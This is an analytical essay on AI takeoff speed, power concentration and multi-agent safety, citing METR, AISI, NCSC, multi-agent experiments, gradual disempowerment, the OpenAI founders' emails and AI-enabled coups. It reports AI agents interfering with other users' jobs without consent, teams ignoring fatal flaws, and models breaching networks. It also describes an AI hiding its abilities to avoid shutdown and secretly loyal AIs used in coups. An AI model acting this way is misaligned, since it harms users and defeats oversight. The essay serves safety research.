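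Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth on some measure and still surprise people. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. The jump from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but the jump from 66 to 200 changes everything. Yudkowsky also thought that economic output might give no warning, because regulators would keep imperfect AI out of the economy, and an AI that expected people to shut it down might hide its abilities.

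The two then argued at length about Yudkowsky's old comparison of chimpanzees with humans. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for building technology, so a large improvement was still easy to make. AI companies, by contrast, constantly search for ways to make their products more useful. This persuaded Alexander not to give the comparison much weight.

World output is still growing by far less than 19% a year, so Christiano's test remains open. He also predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it, and that has happened. But research has sped up without much effect on world output, which is the kind of missing warning that concerned Yudkowsky. Even a gradual takeoff might not be shared, because rivals can use the extra time only if they can see what the leader is doing.

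### Acceleration inside one company

The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. The main measure in the published version is Anthropic's own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

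Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. METR was more confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change.

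If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better software and from more computation. Let s be the share that used to come from software. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, total progress doubles only when software improves

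(1 + s) / s

times as fast as before. That is three times if software used to supply half of the progress, and 2.5 times if it supplied two-thirds. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental computation matter equally, and software progress rises with the square root of each. A two- to threefold gain from labour alone then takes four to nine times as much labour. Since the easiest ideas go first, she puts the figure today at perhaps ten.

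Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems consistent with the figure of ten, though the agreement may be partly luck. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's reasoning also partly supports Hanson, because it implies that a company whose researchers work ten times as fast only doubles its progress unless it can get more computers from the rest of the economy.

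Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR had already concluded, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of 15 July might have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

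### Can AI choose the right experiments?

For progress to keep accelerating, AI will have to do more than write code faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can decide which experiments to run. A model proposes an experiment, a separate coding model carries it out on a single GPU, and the first model interprets the result and proposes another. The first model has 40 hours of GPU time for each of eight research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, and compared how much GPU time each model needed to match the best expert on a task.

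Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. On that trend, a developer with a three-month lead gets twice as much out of every hour of experiments.

The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' scores, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The newest models mostly reach a good result sooner, and their final results have not improved as much. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the scientific literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the tasks may not require one. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly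 half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

Models seem weaker at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the benchmark's answers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. A company whose AI runs experiments very well may still need people to choose its research direction, and its rivals can hire people to do the same.

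### How far apart the developers are

On 6 October 2026, the index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 68.9%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 67.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.1%. Models from Meta and Xiaomi followed with 58.2% and 55.2%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the order may have changed.

The lead has changed before. In late 2025 and early 2026, nearly all insiders thought Anthropic had pulled ahead where it mattered, especially in coding agents, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. By the end of April, OpenAI's Codex had rapidly closed the gap with Anthropic's Claude Code, as Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported. The best downloadable models are Chinese and trail the leaders by some months. Anyone with enough hardware can run them, which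 limits how far the rest of the world can fall behind.

Hardware is less evenly spread. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two sites don't show how two countries compare, but Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. A US lead therefore looks more durable than any one American company's, and it would matter most if the government took over the leading projects.

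A rival with plenty of computers can also close some of the gap with a leader. Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. This raised its efficiency by an estimated 38%, equal to about six weeks of progress on their trend, and increased the total cost by 53%. The efficiency estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero.

The scores of released models can understate the gap between developers, because developers keep stronger models for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit an unchanged rate of progress with a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos. The steady acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. No outsider has published a comparable study of OpenAI's or Google's internal models alongside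 Anthropic's, so the gap between the developers' internal models could be much wider than the gap between their public ones, or just as narrow.

METR found that progress had sped up 1.9-fold for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4-fold when it included models from all developers. This might mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, but METR offered two other possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other developers might tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

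A company could also build a decisive lead slowly. The research organisation RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that sustains itself until rivals can no longer catch up. Better AI leads to wider use, which pays for better AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew tenfold and 3.5-fold a year, the faster one would have about eight times the other's revenue after two years. No company can keep growing tenfold a year for long, but while it did, it could spend the revenue on computers.

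### What a software explosion would need

AI has sped up progress so far, but for a small lead to become overwhelming, progress would probably have to keep accelerating. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops that could cause this, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or expands the whole chain of production from raw materials to finished computers. An explosion in software alone needs no new factories, so they expect it to concentrate power in one company or country. An explosion through the whole chain would involve many countries and industries, much as Hanson expects.

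The research group Forethought has modelled the software loop, on the assumption that AI already does all AI research. The most important parameter is the number of times software must double in efficiency before the *pace* of improvement doubles. Call this number N, and let d be the time the first doubling takes at the initial pace. If N stays constant, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the total time until software improves without limit is

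T = N × d / ln 2.

With N = 3 and d = 1.2 months, T is 5.2 months. In reality, software would run into a physical limit first. N depends on the returns to research. If ideas very quickly become harder to find, the pace never doubles and there is no explosion. Forethought's central guess for N is about 5, but it could be as low as 2 or above 10.

Training time matters nearly as much, because a better algorithm often has no effect until developers train a new model with it. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) compares how many months the explosion would take under different assumptions:

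| Software doublings before the pace doubles (N) | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The bottom row also assumes a faster start. Even the explosion in that row takes slightly more than three months with retraining, so a rival three months behind would begin its own before the leader had finished.

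The rival might still be helpless against the leader. In the case without retraining where N is 3 and T is 5.2 months, a rival following the same path three months behind has improved its software only about fivefold by the time the leader reaches the limit. The doubling time shrinks as the explosion goes on, so Millidge's first condition can fail at the start and hold near the end. The rival reaches the limit three months after the leader, unless the leader has used those months to stop it. The outcome would depend on Millidge's second condition, how quickly superior ability becomes control.

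A shortage of computing power could prevent any of this. The models assume that software improves while the stock of computers stays fixed, but researchers need computers for experiments, and if those experiments can't be made smaller as AI improves, they will slow the rest of the research. Forethought has looked for a similar bottleneck in training data and doubts that it would stop an explosion. METR saw nothing at Anthropic that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the company redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

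Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model. The estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone would be enough for a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill grows as fast on the huge, messy experiments at the frontier as it does on small tasks with quick feedback.

### Which measurements would settle it

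Evidence from 2026 has weakened one part of Hanson's argument. He thought a project's efforts to improve itself would matter little compared with everyone else's work, but Anthropic's AI now seems to be the main reason the company is progressing twice as fast. His expectation that rivals would stay close has held up much better. Anthropic made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a published report could speed up competitors, knowledge spreads as easily as Hanson supposed, but a company that knows this can choose to publish less.

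The answer depends mostly on whether the acceleration spreads to rivals. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its pace doubles. If its rival's pace doubles on the same day, the rival needs only six weeks to reach the leader's current position. If the rival's pace doubles three months later, when it reaches the point where the leader sped up, the lag stays at three months but represents twice as much progress. If the rival never speeds up, then after a year it will need another fifteen months to reach where the leader is by then. Hanson's argument implies something between the first two cases, while a runaway leader requires something closer to the last.

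These outcomes differ enough that fairly rough measurements can distinguish them. Even if the leader's pace had increased only 1.5-fold, the lower end of METR's confidence interval, a rival that hadn't sped up would be nine months behind after a year. An evaluator would have to score several developers' internal models on the same tests and date each model by when it finished training rather than when the public first saw it. Repeating this every few months would show whether the lag was growing. To estimate N, the evaluator would also need to know how much of each gain came from software and how much from extra computation.

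Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the tests may not keep up, because research-related abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Access is the other obstacle. METR has shown that one company will open its records to outsiders for eleven weeks, but a comparison needs several competitors to do so at once, and the company furthest ahead has the most to lose if the others find out.

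## Are people safe among many AIs?

If the leading developers stay close in capability, no single AI project will be able to defeat the rest. People would then depend on many AIs holding one another in check, as Hanson and Millidge hope. That could fail even if no AI came close to ruling. Groups of AIs may behave worse than their members would alone, and attackers may advance faster than defenders. Competition may also steadily reduce people's influence even if nobody attacks them.

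### Nine agents and a hospital program

Developers mostly test how an AI behaves on its own with one user. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model still behaves well when copies of it work as a team. In one experiment, Claude models wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest allowed, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

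In some runs, one agent wrote the whole program. In others, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a lone agent, equivalent to missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

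More capable models don't always make worse teams. When the agents built a news recommender, they had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones, because most of the popular ones were misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

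Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all of these less often than lone agents. Across the five models, lone agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for these behaviours. This is a correlation, and on the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

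Suppose, for illustration, that a lone agent fixes a serious problem 80% of the time. If nine agents each independently did the same, all nine would fail to act only about once in two million cases. Diffusion of responsibility would have to lower each member's chance of acting to about 16% before the team was no more reliable than the lone agent. Adding more AIs as checks on one another therefore helps only if each still treats checking as its job.

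This poses a difficulty for Drexler's open agencies, because an agent that keeps to a narrow task may also ignore a fatal mistake in another agent's part of the program.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Srinivasan and colleagues had the most success when the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Sepsis teams with both measures did about as well as lone agents. A similar combination worked best for teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate opinion about an election.

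### When every user has a separate agent

Those teams worked towards a shared goal, but in a world of many AIs, agents will often serve people who want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings and chose tasks that a current model could easily do for one person.

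In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers wanted their corrections merged into shared software before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to free a slot by rebooking a patient with a routine appointment. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows are percentages of the best achievable result, and the clinic row is the percentage of cases in which both patients got a suitable appointment.

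| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 or 8 |
| Software deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, groups of users had personal assistants order food or book a trip together, and one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team. The assistants nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before that agent ordered in only 47–67% of cases. In more than half of the runs with Claude teams, at least one agent also made an unsupported claim about a person.

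Participation fell as groups grew. When four Claude Sonnet 5 agents shared the computing budget, 66% of them did something during the night, but when sixteen shared it, only 10% did. The larger group therefore averaged fewer active agents, about 1.6 compared with 2.6, although the scenarios also differed. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually finished more valuable work, so a high total does not mean that every user was treated well.

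A single agent did better than many separate ones at the kind of coordination problem that Bostrom thought a singleton would solve. But the experimenters could trust that agent because it had no interests of its own and no means of keeping power, so we can't infer anything from its success about the danger of a bad ruler.

The remedies also didn't always require a leader. The clinic teams improved when every agent received the same rules, including one against offering urgent patients only a place on a waiting list. For the personal assistants, putting one agent in charge of the order worked no better than running the task again. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages helped much more, recovering 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. This is encouraging for Hanson, who wants to rely mainly on common rules, though here somebody outside the group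 wrote and enforced them.

### Agents that think alike

Many AIs may also make the same mistake together. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip led most of them to crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people's journeys took 44 minutes and the agents' took 80, because the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided.

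Small differences between agents can help a group complete more tasks. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that saw the same record of a shared resource. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of completed tasks from about 6 to 7.25 for one model and from 5 to 7.25 for another. Giving all nine the same number did not produce this gain, and different numbers did not clearly help two other models. A world with thousands of AI owners but only a few underlying models may therefore be much less varied than it looks.

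### From small groups to a society

None of these experiments included an AI with the goal of taking over, so none tested whether the others would stop one. They also left out most of the safeguards that supporters of having many AIs rely on. The agents had no courts, no property to lose and little reason to care about their reputation after the task ended. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and deliberately gave them conflicting goals. A company that deployed such teams for years would presumably notice and correct some of the failures, as human organisations do.

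The hope for checks and balances rests partly on the assumption that AIs which behave well individually will also behave well together. The experiments are more informative about this assumption, and they show that it can fail without any malice. Some of the failures got worse as groups grew, and a society has millions of agents and no experimenter to appoint a lead agent. Real institutions might make up for this, but people have to build them before the agents arrive.

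### Attack and defence in 2026

Good behaviour among most AIs won't protect people if a few bad ones can do unlimited damage. The best recent evidence on attack and defence comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures how well models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for its hardest network, which represents a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI followed many recommended security practices and planted no weakness for the models to find.

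Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to build the test network and expected it to hold for much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the protected research systems in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168.

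The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits of the test. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. One standard protection was off for technical reasons, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. But AISI thought better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results.

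The test affects the argument about a runaway leader as well as the argument about crime. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading AI wins if it can attack before the second AI has prepared its defence. If breaking in takes less than a day, a defence that starts after the danger becomes obvious will probably be too late. But breaking into one small network is much easier than permanently disabling a rival developer, which would have backups, staff and government support.

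Evidence from real attacks is more reassuring. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, described attacks by people using AI agents. The journalist Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen this rise since September. The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. Their activity was also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

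These findings are compatible. The NCSC described what attackers do with cheap tools, while AISI measured what the best models can do. Good practice also includes watching for intruders and responding to them, which AISI's test network lacked. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC did not take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the agency thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of its standards. It also expected models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027. Its reassuring finding about good practice could be out of date soon after that.

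Defenders have AI too. NCSC chief Richard Horne said that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders can find many flaws first if they get the strongest models some months before attackers get comparable ones. This advantage shrinks if attackers buy illicit access to the strongest models.

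Finding a flaw is also only part of a defender's work. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). His argument starts from a maxim that attackers face technical problems, while defenders often face organisational ones. A hospital, for example, may need several people's permission to shut down its records system for an update. So attacks that good practice could prevent may succeed anyway. An AI looking for computing power wouldn't need to defeat the best-protected organisations if enough others had left their machines exposed.

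Software may be unusually easy to defend, because an engineer can write one fix and send it to every affected computer. People have no similarly quick way to protect themselves against a new disease.

### Losing influence without a fight

Jan Kulveit, who defended gradual change against pivotal acts, thinks that a catastrophe could be gradual too. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of society without any sudden advance in AI or any AI trying to take over. They say that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't function without people, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. When AI takes over people's work, it can weaken both people's influence over these systems and the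 systems' dependence on people.

In the economy, a company that replaces workers with cheaper and better AI will outcompete one that doesn't. As wages fall, people who live on them can buy less, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. Investors also leave more decisions to AI because it earns higher returns. If wages fell from 60% of all income to 3% while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would halve. If the economy grew a hundredfold instead, total wages would rise fivefold, but workers' share of spending would still fall to a twentieth of what it was. People could become richer and still lose most of their economic influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) outlines a worse case, in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to survive.

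Culture has so far depended on people to create stories and beliefs, choose among them and pass them on, so an idea that ruins the people who hold it has some difficulty spreading. If AI systems write most of what people read, decide what to show them and keep them company, ideas can spread because they suit those systems or hold attention, even if those ideas harm people. Culture might also change too quickly for anyone to recognise the harm and resist it.

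Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. This gives even people without a vote some power, because they can strike or refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AI for administration and policing loses less by ignoring its citizens. Some governments funded by oil revenue already have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Elections might continue, but officials would increasingly rely on AI to assess what a law does and whether it is working.

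People can often use their influence over the economy, culture or government to correct one of the others, as when voters make a government regulate a powerful industry. But wealth also buys political influence, culture shapes what voters demand, and governments write the rules for both business and the media. Losing influence in one area can therefore make it harder to recover influence in the others. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss could become irreversible.

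*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario and points out that it assumes AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could bring strikes, new political parties or a financial crisis that cuts off money for data centres. People would also have the most power early on, while AI companies still needed workers, customers and planning permission. But people would have to use that power before they lost it, and a country that slowed AI development might fall behind those that didn't.

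### Critch's production web

Critch had described a similar danger in March 2021, a year before he criticised pivotal acts. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine causes it. In one, companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, then let it replace their managers. These automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

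Critch uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that doesn't depend much on which agents carry out its parts. His main example is competition to produce. If one company slows down to protect drinking water, a rival can take its customers, so persuading or replacing a particular company changes little.

A reader asked where the harm would come from if the AIs were faithful to their owners. A company run by such an AI could be fully automated and as efficient as any other, and it was unclear when the company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If the shareholders wanted clean water, they could presumably tell the AI to stop polluting.

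AIs that faithfully serve their owners could still harm them. Suppose that 100 companies each have one owner, and that a cheaper process earns a company's owner 2 units but does 10 units of damage, spread equally over all 100 owners. Each owner gains 1.9 units if only their own company adopts it. If every company does, each owner gains 2 and loses 10, a net loss of 8, even though every AI made the best choice for its owner given what the others did. The owners could agree to ban the process, and their AIs might help them negotiate and enforce the ban, but it would have to bind every company. People who own no company would also need someone to represent them.

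Critch therefore shares much of Yudkowsky's worry about unrestrained competition, but he doesn't want one group to end it by seizing control. A single ruling AI might not solve the problem either, since it wouldn't need people's work and taxes any more than many AIs would. Kulveit and colleagues propose regulation, international coordination and better ways to strengthen human influence.

### What would make many AIs safe

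Many AIs can protect people only if the safe ones reliably stop a dangerous one, even when that isn't their assigned task. Researchers could test this by secretly giving one agent a harmful aim, placing it among agents from several developers that serve different users, and checking whether the others still stop it as the group grows. By the earlier rough rule, ten projects are safer than one only if they stop more than nine in ten failures, so a lower success rate in these tests would be a bad sign, particularly if mixing different models didn't raise it.

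Defence must also keep up with attack as strong models spread. AISI could repeat its test with AI defenders that have the same budget as the attackers and can respond during the attack. The NCSC could track how many organisations that follow its advice still suffer serious break-ins. If that number stays low after downloadable models catch up with GPT-6.2 Astra, the case for many AIs will be stronger. An earlier indication would be how long it takes to fix a newly discovered flaw on most computers, because attackers can use the flaw until then.

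Gradual disempowerment would be harder to detect, since there might be no incident to investigate. Statisticians could track how much income goes to people who own little property, and how much government revenue still comes from their work. People also need to be able to take decisions back from AI. A ministry could test whether it can do this by doing some of its work without AI for a month, while it still employs people who know how to do it.

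## Who could be trusted with that much power?

The people building a single superintelligence decide whom it will obey, so the question of trust remains even if one carefully built AI can look like a better choice than a world of many that might fail to keep people safe. Critch and Hanson argued that a plan to take control does harm long before it succeeds, because of how the planners behave and how everyone else reacts. The emails of OpenAI's founders are a partial test of this claim, since the founders feared a rival's plans and later one another's.

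### What OpenAI's founders feared

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. *OpenAI Email Archives*, which collects emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and from OpenAI's own website, records that in June Altman proposed a laboratory that would use AI to empower individuals, because a distributed future seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology. Musk agreed to the whole plan, which was meant to spread power but left decisions to five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, where the technology's proper use wasn't obvious.

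OpenAI opened in December 2015. Greg Brockman, another founder, explained a few months later that many agents of similar ability could "keep any one bad actor in check", which is essentially Millidge's argument for many AIs. Musk, meanwhile, wrote in an email that DeepMind was causing him extreme stress, and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. He offered no evidence in the email for this description of DeepMind's aims.

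By summer 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars and a for-profit company. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published in response to the lawsuit, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, which would leave him with about a quarter of the influence. An intermediary reported that he also wanted 50–60% of the shares.

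On 20 September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, objected that these terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they opposed a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them that their greatest power over him was that they could leave. They disagreed, because once OpenAI was close to AGI, the company would matter far more than anyone who left. They also had doubts about Altman and asked why he cared so much about being chief executive. They admitted that they had neglected the question of control partly because they were thinking about their shares. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

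The emails are strong evidence of what the founders feared, because the founders wrote them to each other at the time. They are weaker evidence of what Musk would have done with control, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish on its website.

Altman's later testimony deserves less weight, since he was a defendant describing events from years before. He told jurors in May 2026 that the founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and that Musk suggested it might pass to his children (Fortune, 2026). Altman also said that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whose account was right, and the judge dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*,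 2026). A lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) said the trial left open how far a nonprofit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public.

### Did the fear slow anyone down?

OpenAI says its founders nearly accepted Musk's terms but refused because they feared what he might do with the company.

In most other ways OpenAI seems to have intensified the race. Hours before its founders announced it, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits huge counteroffers, and suggested paying each of them $100,000–200,000 a year more. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, so that unscrupulous people couldn't copy it. His plan of July 2017 included securing "an overwhelming hardware advantage", if possible through exclusive access to a new company's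 chips. In early 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Brockman answered that OpenAI must not risk destroying the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and in the same email proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. Musk left that February and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023.

The emails can't show how fast Google would have moved without a competitor, and it was already spending heavily. The founders also got part of what they wanted, because several companies now have AI of similar ability and none of them has sole control. Whether that is a success depends on whether an extra project reduces the danger or adds to it. But the emails do support Critch and Hanson on a narrower point, because they show that people who suspected a rival of wanting sole control didn't wait for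 proof before spending more, hiring faster and planning to share less.

OpenAI also tried to restrain its own leader by giving its board the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. The board used that power against Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to resign, Altman was back within days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. According to California Insider, Altman later said of the board's power to fire him that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. Whether or not the directors were right to dismiss him, the check failed the first time they used it.

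### Seizing power without followers

Altman's staff had so much influence in 2023 because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. Rulers have always depended on other people too, even when they ignored elections and courts. A general who orders a coup needs soldiers to obey, and a president who cancels an election needs officials to comply.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove leaders' dependence on other people's cooperation. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader can replace people who might refuse an order with machines that won't. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs the help of 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI cuts the number of people needed to 20, the chance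 rises to about 82%.

A second route is a *secret loyalty*. An engineer or executive could train an AI to serve one person while behaving normally in every test. If governments and armies adopted it widely, that person could give it an order that nobody else expected. An AI that helps design its successors could also build the same loyalty into them.

The remaining route is exclusive access. A few people inside the leading project might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They could put millions of copies to work on seizing power before outsiders knew the systems existed. Developers already keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, so this route differs from current practice only in degree.

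This argument is conjecture about how people would use AI systems more capable than those of 2025. Its historical premise is much better supported, because soldiers and officials have often stopped coups by refusing to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers prohibit their AIs from helping with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent bodies.

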